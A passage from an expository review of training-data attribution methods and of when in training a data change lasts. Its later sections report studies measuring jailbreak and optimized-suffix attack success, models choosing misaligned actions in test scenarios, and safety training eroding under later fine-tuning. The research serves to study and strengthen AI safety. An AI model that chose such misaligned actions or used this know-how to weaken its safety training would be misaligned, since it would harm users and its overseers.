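The formula assumes that training has reached a single minimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction from it. Neural networks don't meet these conditions, so researchers usually add a damping constant to the curvature matrix H to keep it invertible. The formula also has no term for when the model trained on an example, so it can't separate the effect of training on it early from that of training on it late.

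### Adding up the steps

TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, credits an example with the fall in test loss at every step that used it. If each step uses one example, the ideal score is

Σ [ℓ_test(w_t) − ℓ_test(w_(t+1))]

where the sum covers the steps that used example i. The practical version replaces each fall with an estimate from gradients:

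TracIn(i) = Σ η_t ∇ℓ_test(w_t) · ∇ℓ_i(w_t)

The learning rate η_t sets the size of the step. The inner product is positive if a step that lowers the loss on the training example also lowers it on the test example, so a positive score means that the training example helps. Influence functions use the opposite sign convention. The estimate is close for small steps. In a small model trained on handwritten digits, the estimated and actual changes in test loss correlated at .978.

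Each term in the ideal score is an increment, with its sign reversed because a loss should fall. The scores of all the training examples add up to exactly the total fall in test loss, so TracIn divides the model's progress on a test example among the training examples, which no score computed at the final weights does.

Computing every term would mean replaying the whole run, so researchers compute the gradients at a few checkpoints and add up the results. Pruthi and colleagues tested which checkpoints to use by comparing the scores with TracIn scores from every step. Checkpoints where the loss was falling quickly reproduced the full scores better than the same number of evenly spaced ones. A single checkpoint from the middle of training did better than the last one, because the gradients are tiny once the loss has flattened. They recommend taking more checkpoints where the loss falls faster,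 but avoiding the very start of training, when the loss fluctuates.

Choosing checkpoints where the loss falls quickly is the increase rule applied to checkpoints, but the test is biased toward it. The full TracIn scores are sums of estimated falls in loss, so these checkpoints are likely to reproduce them. The result helps compute TracIn with less work, but it doesn't show that the highest-scoring examples matter most to the final model. Testing that would require retraining.

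Which training examples rank highest also depends on the checkpoint. In one experiment, Pruthi and colleagues gave 10% of a set of photographs wrong labels, then ranked all the photographs by how much each influenced its own loss. This influence tends to be high for mislabeled photographs. The top of the ranking contained more mislabeled deer and frogs at the 30th checkpoint, and more mislabeled trucks at the 150th. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that the model learns different classes at different times. Someone who used only one of these checkpoints would miss some of the errors.

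### When later steps erase an early effect

TracIn measures the change in loss at each step, not how much of that change lasts. The earlier four-layer example shows the difference if its layers are treated as training steps, each using one training example. The level is then the total fall in test loss so far, and again only a quarter of the fall from steps 1 and 2 remains after step 3.

| Step | Increment (ideal TracIn score) | Transmission | Effect of skipping the step on the final level |
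|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.75 | 1 | −0.75 |
| 4 | −0.25 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Sum | 4 | | 0.25 |

TracIn gives the second example a score of 4, but training without it would lower the final level by only 1. If the first example had come after the erasing step, leaving it out would also lower the final level by 1, although its TracIn score would still be only a quarter of the second example's.

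Unlike the effects of skipping single steps, TracIn scores have the advantage of adding up to the final level. Pruthi and colleagues give a related reason for preferring TracIn scores. If the training data contain two copies of an example, removing one may change nothing, even though the two together matter. A test that removes one example at a time would then score both copies zero.

Unrolled differentiation estimates the effect of skipping a step by following it through the rest of the run. If example i appears once, at step k, giving it slightly more weight changes the final weights in proportion to

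−η_k (I − η_(T−1)H_(T−1)) ... (I − η_(k+1)H_(k+1)) ∇ℓ_i(w_k)

where T is the total number of steps and I is the identity matrix. Each bracket shows how one later step passes on a small change in the weights, so their product is a matrix version of transmission.

Exact unrolling takes a lot of memory or compute. The method in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, called SOURCE, divides the run into a few segments and treats the average curvature and gradients as constant within each one. The share of a change that survives a segment is then

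exp(−ηKσ)

where K is the number of steps in the segment and σ is the curvature in the direction of the change. Take a segment of 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. A change in a direction with curvature 1 almost disappears, with less than 0.01% left, while about 90% survives in a direction with curvature 0.01. In steep directions, later batches quickly pull the weights back to where they would have been. An early example can therefore leave a lasting mark only in fairly flat directions, unless later training takes a different course because of it.

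*Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) shows this kind of erasure by changing only the order of the training data. Each run trained a model for 600 steps on the same 153,600 samples, with extra repetitions of certain associations placed either early or late. With artificial forgetting added throughout training, the model retained 23% of these associations after early repetition and more than 99% after late repetition. Without the added forgetting, the two orders gave nearly the same result, so the gap depends on how strongly later steps erase earlier learning.

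When the whole run is one segment, SOURCE's formula is approximately the influence function with damping 1/(ηK). The final-model approach is therefore roughly a whole-run calculation that assumes conditions stayed the same throughout. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that influence functions approximate unrolling once training is long enough, even if the loss has more than one minimum. The two approaches should differ most when training stops early or has distinct stages.

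Mlodozeniec and colleagues add that both approaches can miss an effect if researchers look only at the average over training runs. In a small regression problem, removing one data point changed the average prediction modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run.

### Which approach predicts retraining better?

The usual test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers draw perhaps 100 random subsets of the training data, each containing half the examples, and retrain the model on each. For every subset, they add up the examples' attribution scores, then check how well these sums rank the retrained models' outputs. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes this from retrieval tests, which check whether a method ranks known supporting examples first.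 Retrieval tests don't measure how the model's outputs change when its training data changes, as the retraining test does.

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* used this test on regression, image classification, text classification and language modeling. With scores from a single trained model, SOURCE beat TracIn, TRAK and influence functions on every task. With scores averaged over ten trained models, it was still the best on all but one task.

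They also tested two harder cases. In the first, they stopped training after three passes through partly corrupted data. TracIn did better than influence functions here, although it had done worse on models trained almost to convergence. In the second, they trained a model on one dataset and then on another, and asked which examples from the first dataset still affected the final model. SOURCE performed strongly in both cases, which is good evidence for following an effect through later training. No method predicted the effect of removing a single example well. Random variation between training runs can easily hide such a small effect.

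Influence functions did worse partly because of how researchers computed them. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) replaced a common shortcut for H⁻¹ with a more accurate iterative method. Influence functions then scored around .5 in many settings, and averaging over several trained models often raised this to .6. For one image classifier, the averaged score rose from .25 with the shortcut to .6 with the more accurate method. Much of the gain came from flat directions, which the calculation neglects if it stops too early. More accurate calculations also improved SOURCE in most settings. A poor result for influence functions is therefore weak evidence against using the final model unless the researchers computed H⁻¹ well.

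Whole-run methods have their own approximation errors. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, removed an example from one training step, kept every later batch the same, and compared the actual change in loss with the estimate. Existing methods assumed plain gradient descent, while most large models train with AdamW, an algorithm that carries information from earlier gradients into later steps. Unrolling AdamW itself gave better estimates. These are the rank correlations with the actual changes, at the highest and lowest learning rates for three of the models:

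| Model | Learning rate | Unrolling that assumes plain gradient descent | Unrolling of AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 0.001 | .015 | .090 |
| Small image classifier | 0.00001 | .526 | .791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | .372 | .734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | .480 | .842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | .156 | .276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | .330 | .665 |

These correlations aren't comparable with the .5 and .6 for influence functions, which come from removing half the data and retraining, but they show how fragile unrolling can be. The error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run, because each step adds a small approximation error. The estimates are therefore worst for examples seen early in training, where following later training should improve most on a score at the final weights.

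Deng and colleagues found that, for choosing data during training, looking a few steps ahead usually worked at least as well as using scores from a complete earlier run. In one small model, the best number of steps to look ahead was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 25 at 0.0001. Looking fewer steps ahead misses some of the later erasing but accumulates less error.

MAGIC avoids this accumulation by computing the exact derivative through the whole run, but it needs a separate backward pass through training for every prediction. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to reduce this computation by estimating the scores for many predictions together.

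In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own actions, following the later effects of training data also seems to help. *RL-IF* (2026) does this for two simulated robots, and its scores predicted the effect of removing groups of 4,096 training records substantially better than TracIn's did. For language models, however, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers deleted or reweighted the data.

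### Influence at each stage of training

Both approaches produce one score per example. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, instead follow an example's influence from checkpoint to checkpoint. They use the Bayesian influence function:

BIF(i, φ) = −Cov(ℓ_i(w), φ(w))

The covariance is computed over a distribution of weights that fit the training data, rather than at one set of weights. In practice, the method starts from a checkpoint and takes many small, noisy training steps, with a penalty that keeps the weights nearby. At each step it records the loss on training example i and the loss on a test example. If the two losses tend to fall together, the covariance is positive and the score is negative, so example i helps. The method doesn't need to invert H, and it works at checkpoints far from a minimum.

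It can even score an example that the model hasn't trained on yet, by estimating how training on it would affect the model.

Lee and colleagues predict that influence can peak when a model moves from one kind of solution, or phase, to another. Suppose the distribution of weights is split between an old phase U, with probability p_U, and a new phase V, with probability p_V. The covariance between the losses on examples i and j then has two parts. One is the average covariance within each phase. The other comes from the difference between the phases:

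p_U p_V (μ_iU − μ_iV)(μ_jU − μ_jV)

where μ_iU is the average loss on example i in phase U, and the other means follow the same pattern.

Suppose the new phase lowers the loss on example i from 3 to 1 and the loss on example j from 2 to 1. The product of the two differences is 2. When the new phase has 10% of the probability, p_U p_V is .09 and the between-phase term is .18. The term peaks at .50 at an even split, where p_U p_V is .25, and falls back to .18 when the new phase has 90%. If the new phase instead raised the loss on example j from 1 to 2, the term would be −.50 at the even split, and example i would look harmful to example j.

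In the theory that Lee and colleagues use, the log-odds of the new phase grow roughly linearly as data accumulate, so its probability, p_V, follows an S-shaped logistic curve. The slope of this curve is proportional to p_V(1 − p_V), which equals p_U p_V. The between-phase influence therefore peaks where p_V rises fastest, so applying the peak rule to influence would give the same date as applying the increase rule to p_V.

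The prediction holds only if the between-phase term is large compared with the influence within each phase. The prediction also describes an idealized Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over many sets of weights, whereas a real training run has only one set at a time. Lee and colleagues call this difference the main theoretical weakness of their framework.

### Dogs, cats and sparrows

They tested the prediction on a small linear network that learns the features of eight living things. The network first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats.

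Early in training, the dog example helped the network learn about the sparrow, because both are animals. Later it hurt, because the network had to learn how mammals differ from birds. The dog example helped with the cat for longer and became harmful only when the network began to tell dogs from cats. Harmful influence peaked when the network's internal representations of the two items moved apart.

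Lee and colleagues checked this by retraining the network without the dog and comparing the losses throughout training. The differences followed a similar pattern, including the changes of sign. This match is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers had chosen the Bayesian method's settings to fit these differences as closely as possible. But a mathematical derivation for the same network, which had no such settings, gave a similar pattern, and so did classical influence functions with damping, computed at each checkpoint. So the timing of the measurement matters more here than the choice between the Bayesian and classical formulas.

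### Induction patterns in a language model

Lee and colleagues then studied Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They grouped tokens by their role in the text and measured the average influence between groups. Very early in training, learning to predict opening brackets improved the model's predictions of closing brackets, and vice versa, but each soon began to worsen the other as the model learned to tell them apart.

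Tokens that continue a repeated pattern began to influence one another more strongly at about step 128. This influence peaked near step 30,000 and then declined. The rise began a little before the onset of induction heads, which was at about step 390 according to Aoyama and colleagues' formula. The peak came tens of thousands of steps after the heads formed, so it doesn't show when they formed.

The transition was clearer in a second Pythia-14M model, trained with a checkpoint every 100 steps. As induction heads formed, influence between repeated tokens rose sharply, peaked and then leveled off. The heads' induction scores began to rise just before the influence did. In both models, the start of the rise in influence is therefore a better sign of the transition than its peak.

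Influence in the language models may stay high because it was measured with correlations, which were chosen because they were more stable than covariances. If the between-phase term dominates, p_U p_V appears in both the covariance and the variances, so it cancels out of the correlation. The correlation can then stay near its maximum on both sides of the even split, without the peak that the theory predicts for the covariance.

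*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) defines a batch's influence as how much its update reduces the squared distance between the current weights and the final ones. By this definition, influence peaks where the squared distance falls fastest, which in Pythia-1.4B was around step 40,000 of 143,000. The distance itself is lowest at the end of training, when it reaches zero.

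That date describes the weights as a whole, not any particular ability. Induction heads formed long before step 40,000, at a time when the average influence by this measure was much lower. For most of the first 70,000 steps, at most about 1% of examples moved the weights away from their final values. Near the end, 8–10% did, though those examples could still have taught the model something. Across 18 training runs, texts about literature tended to push the weights more towards their final values early on, and texts about science and technology did so later. The early part of this result is less certain, because the estimates from checkpoints correlated with exact values at only .62 in an early interval, compared with .95 in a late one.

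### Removing an example for a short time

If influence shows when an example matters, removing the example when its influence peaks should have the largest effect. Lee and colleagues tested this in the network of living things, which they trained for 10,000 epochs (passes through the data). In each run they removed the dog for 100 epochs, with starting points 200 epochs apart across runs. They summed the difference in loss between this run and an uninterrupted one over those 100 epochs.

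For the cat, removing the dog did the most harm at around epoch 3,000 and the most good at around epoch 6,000. The dog's influence was also most helpful at the first of these times and most harmful at the second. The critical time for the sparrow came earlier, as expected, because the network learns to separate mammals from birds before it separates dogs from cats.

This is good evidence that the influence curve predicts the immediate effect of removing an example. It isn't evidence about the final network, because the measurement ended when the dog returned. In terms of the transmission model, the experiment measured the change at the point where the researchers made it, but not the share that lasted. That share was probably close to zero, because each living thing has its own separate input, so a network that trains for long enough can learn the cat's features perfectly with or without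 the dog.

### Giving induction patterns more weight

The other experiment used a transformer with 3 million parameters, trained for 15,000 steps on ordinary text. Lee and colleagues quadrupled the loss on tokens that continue a repeated pattern, but only for 500 steps. They tried six windows, starting at steps 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000. Every run had the same initial weights and data order, so only the change in loss weighting could cause systematic differences.

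Without extra weight, induction heads formed around step 7,000, and the strongest head's induction score peaked at about step 9,000. Extra weight in the two earliest windows delayed the heads or kept stable ones from forming. Extra weight from step 2,000 to 2,500 hardly changed the timing, although the score stayed high for longer after its peak. In the windows starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000, the score jumped while the extra weight was still applied, and heads formed as early as step 5,000.

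In the unmodified model, influence among these tokens strengthened slowly for about 2,000 steps and quickly after that. The extra weight therefore sped up learning when influence was changing fastest, which supports using the increase rule to time this intervention. The harm from the early windows shows that more of the right data isn't always better.

But the experiment didn't compare the increase rule with the peak rule. The last window ended at step 5,500, before the heads formed in the unmodified model, so no run added weight at the peak of the induction score or just before it. The result shows only that, over the first 5,500 steps, later windows worked better than earlier ones. The model was also very small, and the experiment mainly measured when the heads formed, not how well the finished model performed. Heads that form 2,000 steps early may make little difference by step 15,000.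 The same uncertainty applies to the timing of safety data, where developers care about lasting effects.

### When the scores cancel

An example whose influence changes sign during training can have a total influence near zero. Suppose the dog lowers the loss on the sparrow by 3 points while the network learns what animals have in common, then raises it by 3 points while the network learns to separate mammals from birds. TracIn would give the dog a score of 0, the same as an example that never affected the sparrow. Lee and colleagues warn that methods that add up effects over a run can hide an example's role like this.

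They also acknowledge that the total may still correctly measure the cumulative effect. If both changes last equally well, retraining without the dog would leave the final loss on the sparrow unchanged. The correct answer for a developer deciding whether to delete the dog is then 0, even if the dog had large effects during training that cancelled out.

The total is wrong if one change lasts better than the other. If only a quarter of the early benefit survives but all of the later harm does, the dog raises the final loss by 2.25 points (3 − 0.75), and deleting it would help. Unrolling and SOURCE try to account for this by weighting each effect by its transmission before adding them, while TracIn doesn't. The developer can't tell even from a correct total that showing the dog early and leaving it out later would have been better than keeping or deleting it throughout. To decide that, she needs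 the influence at each stage and an estimate of how much of each effect will last.

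## When in training a change lasts to the final model

Researchers can measure how much of an effect lasts by making the same change at different points in training, letting each run finish, and testing the final models. Some studies apply the change for a limited window and then return to ordinary training, while others keep it in place until training ends. Only the first design can show whether an effect outlasts the change that caused it.

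### Critical learning periods

In animals, briefly losing a sense early in life can permanently impair a skill. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found a similar effect in image classifiers. A temporary defect in the early training images, such as blur, lowered final accuracy even after long training on normal images. Turning the images upside down did no lasting harm. They also found that the weights gain information about the data rapidly at first and then lose some of it, while the strong connections formed early hardly change afterwards.

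*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the main experiment with ResNet-18, training it on defective images for a varying number of epochs and then on normal ones for 160. The loss of accuracy lasted to the end of training. Starting with only 1,000 images also lowered the final accuracy, so an early effect can last even when the images are normal.

In this experiment the defect always began at the start of training, so defects that ended later also lasted longer. The experiment therefore shows that an early change can last, but not which epochs matter most. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports that critical learning periods depend on the depth of the network and the structure of the data. A sensitive period in one model may therefore come at a different point in another, or not at all.

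### Lifting a restriction during a transition

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* comes closer to testing whether the rate of change matters, because it compares the timing of an intervention with measured transitions. BERT abruptly forms attention heads that link grammatically related words, during a steep drop in loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The researchers penalized this kind of attention from the start of training and lifted the penalty at different steps. These are some of the results at step 100,000:

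| Penalty on grammatical attention | Loss | Accuracy on a grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.77 | .74 |
| First 3,000 steps | 1.75 | .75 |
| Throughout | 2.02 | .67 |

The short penalty helped slightly, but its advantage was no longer significant in longer runs. A lasting penalty did much more harm.

Models trained under the penalty learned an alternative strategy, which began to lower the loss sharply at around step 6,000. Lifting the penalty during that transition produced the worst models on every measure. Lifting it afterwards did less damage overall, but the usual spike in grammatical attention never occurred. The pattern held when every model had exactly 50,000 steps to recover, so too little recovery time doesn't explain it.

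This is some evidence that training is especially sensitive while a behavior is changing quickly. In this study, that sensitivity made it the worst time to intervene, whereas in Lee and colleagues' experiment, extra weight on induction patterns sped up learning when influence was changing fastest. A steep rise may show when an intervention will have a large effect, but not whether the effect will be good. This study also dated transitions by the sharpest bend in a curve, not by its steepest part, so it isn't an exact test of the increase rule.

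### Safety data from four starting points

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the other design, in which the change continues to the end of training. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, beginning with text judged safe. After 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, they introduced harmful texts rewritten to explain the danger, harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmful texts with a special warning marker scattered through them. A fourth model, labeled 100%, trained only on safe text.

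The experiment used two methods to generate answers. Ordinary decoding picked each token at random from the ten most probable. SafeBeam, a safety-focused search, kept ten candidate continuations and discarded the half after which the model gave the warning marker the highest probability of coming next. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts for which the model produced harmful text.

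Sam and colleagues tested the base models, then the same models after instruction tuning (training to follow requests, which here included some refusals), and again after fine-tuning on harmless math problems. They also attacked the models with suffixes, strings of text optimized to make a model comply. These start times gave the lowest attack success rates:

| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
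|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on math | About 20% | 0% |
| Optimized suffixes | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The rates appear in charts without exact values. The axes run to 35% for base models, 6% after instruction tuning and 60% after the math fine-tuning. So the differences between start times were at most a few percentage points right after instruction tuning, and clearest after the math fine-tuning. A developer who tested only the instruction-tuned models could easily have concluded that timing hardly mattered. The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the base models.

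Under ordinary decoding, earlier starts made the models, if anything, slightly more likely to comply with harmless requests. Under SafeBeam, earlier starts led to slightly more unnecessary refusals, but the answers the models did give were more helpful.

### Separation and robustness

Sam and colleagues also trained probes on the last layer to distinguish safe from harmful web text. The probes did best when the safety data, including the warning markers, was used from the start of training. Without the markers, introducing the safety data earlier helped only slightly.

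A developer who followed the peak rule would therefore have chosen the 0% model. Under ordinary decoding, the models that started at 20% or 60% were often more robust, so the models' ranking by separation did not match their ranking by robustness. The two rankings matched more closely under SafeBeam, probably because SafeBeam relies on the model's ability to recognize harmful text. Even with SafeBeam, the 0% model did worse against optimized suffixes. The differences in separation were also small, with all charted AUROC scores between about .78 and .83.

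A later start also meant less safety data, as Sam and colleagues acknowledge. The model that started at 0% trained on the mixture with safety data for all 600 billion tokens, the one at 20% for 480 billion, and the one at 60% for 240 billion. The results therefore can't separate the effect of timing from that of amount. But if more safety data always helped, the earliest start would have the advantage, so the difference in amount can't explain why later starts often did better under ordinary decoding. One possible explanation, suggested by Sam and colleagues, is that a first phase of only safe text helps.

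The error bands on the attack success rates come from repeated sampling of answers, not repeated pretraining, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the ranking. The study is evidence against using probe separation to choose among these models, but it doesn't test the increase rule, because the researchers didn't choose any start time by measuring how fast a behavior was changing.

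### The same code in ten windows

In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) varied when a fixed amount of data appeared in training. They trained ten models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens each, of which 5 billion came from a mixture rich in code. Each model got these 5 billion tokens in a different tenth of training. They then measured each final model's loss on new text from the same mixture, and repeated the experiment for three learning rate schedules.

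To predict the best window, they took a model trained on an even mixture and computed its final loss on each of its training batches, in order. This re-evaluation curve is low where the final model retains its training data best. In all three schedules, the best window for the code was where the curve was lowest.

The most informative schedule cut the learning rate to 1% of its maximum after 70% of training. The best window for the code came before this cut, even though loss on new batches fell rapidly after it and was lowest at the end. The window at the start of training, where loss fell fastest over the whole run, wasn't the best either. So neither the highest performance on the training curve nor the fastest improvement identified the best window. However, the curve measured loss on mixed text, and a curve of coding ability alone might have looked different.

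Bergsma and colleagues explain the result with the optimizer, AdamW. At each step, AdamW shrinks all the weights by a small fraction α, the learning rate times a constant called weight decay, and then adds an update. The final weights are therefore a weighted sum of updates, in which step i has the coefficient

c_i = α_i × (1 − α_(i+1)) × ... × (1 − α_T)

where T is the last step. The first factor is the size of the write and the product of the others is its transmission. If α stays at .0002, only about 14% of an update's direct contribution remains after 10,000 more steps, which favors late data. But when the learning rate falls to 1%, α falls with it, so the last update before the cut counts about 100 times as much as the first one after it.

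The coefficients alone overstate the influence of early updates, because as the weights change, an old update may no longer help on the batch that produced it. To correct for this, Bergsma and colleagues multiply a power of the coefficient by a power of the fraction of training completed. This lets them predict the shape of the curve before training, so a developer can find the best window without training a large model twice.

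*How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion in simulations of a simplified learner. With a constant batch size, saving the cleanest data for the end gave the lowest final error, and using it first gave the highest. When the batch size grew towards the end at a particular rate, the order made almost no difference. The best time to add data can therefore depend as much on the training schedule as on the data.

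*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) seems to support introducing code earlier. Code introduced early gave the largest gains on code and could make up a large share of the mixture, while a large share introduced late did harm. But starting earlier at the same share also means more code in total, as with Sam and colleagues' safety data. The midtraining study tested models after further fine-tuning on code. Bergsma and colleagues tested theirs at the end of the run, so their placement experiment doesn't show whether the code ability would have survived training on something else.

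### Alignment data throughout or at the end

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. They added synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations. Some models got these documents throughout training, some only in the last 9%, and some only in a final 1%. They then measured how often each model chose the misaligned action in a short scenario.

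Before post-training, the later the documents came, the more they changed the models' choices. After identical post-training, the order was less clear. The model that got the documents throughout training chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, and the one that got them only at the very end chose it 15.2% of the time. The first model had about ten times as many of these documents, and each version had only one training run, so the two-point gap is weak evidence about timing. The late documents clearly had an effect that lasted through post-training, even though there were far fewer of them.

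Documents about AI systems that behave badly had a less predictable effect. Spread throughout training, they raised the base model's rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%, but after post-training that model made fewer misaligned choices than a model without the extra documents. Adding them late could produce an increase that lasted through post-training. An effect seen right after pretraining may therefore shrink or reverse by the time a developer releases the model.

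Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) controlled the amount of data more closely in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They wrote short first-person reflections on about 10% of the training documents, in the voice of an assistant with a fixed set of values. They then trained two models with 3 billion parameters on the same documents and reflections. For one model, the reflections were spread throughout its 500 billion training tokens, and for the other, they appeared only in the final phase.

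After the same post-training, the model with reflections throughout chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than the model with late reflections, and scored 14 points higher on hard questions about the intended values. In smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, these advantages were only about 4 and 7 points. Late reflections worked as well or better for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), so the best timing differed between two behaviors that developers might both call "safety".

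The advantage on dilemmas appeared only when the post-training answers used the same voice and values as the reflections. Tice and colleagues used standard post-training data that mostly covered other risks, which may be one reason they found less benefit from starting early.

Both studies used the "early" data throughout pretraining, so their results support starting early and continuing, but they don't show whether an early window alone would have the same effect. To test the increase rule, researchers would have to add the same amount of alignment data in short windows before, during and after the behavior's fastest change, then compare the models after post-training.

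### Surviving further fine-tuning

A change that reaches the released model may still disappear when someone else trains that model for another purpose. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* with a 135-million-parameter model. They pretrained it on web text, trained it on music texts until it stopped improving, and then fine-tuned it on chemistry. In some runs, they also mixed some of the music texts into the pretraining data.

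Mixing more music into pretraining hardly affected the loss on music right after the music training. But after the later chemistry training, models that had seen more music during pretraining did better on music. The loss right after the music training therefore couldn't be used to predict how much of the ability each model would later lose.

Feng and colleagues then fixed the total amount of music, so moving a text into pretraining removed it from the later stage. Moving more into pretraining made the models worse at music at first but better after the chemistry training. The researchers conclude that the best split is at neither extreme, which makes sense for a developer who cares about both results. The case against putting all the music in pretraining is weaker for retention alone, because they also report that retention improved consistently as the share in pretraining grew.

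Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* that mixing specialized texts with general ones might help by discouraging the model from simply memorizing the specialized texts, since no batch consists mostly of them.

Minder and colleagues ran a similar test by training their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models became worse at following the intended values, but those that had seen reflections from the start still followed them better than the others. Resistance to jailbreaks lasted much less well. The success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2% for every model. For this behavior, including a small amount of safety data in the last stage of training mattered more than how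 early the model had first seen such data.
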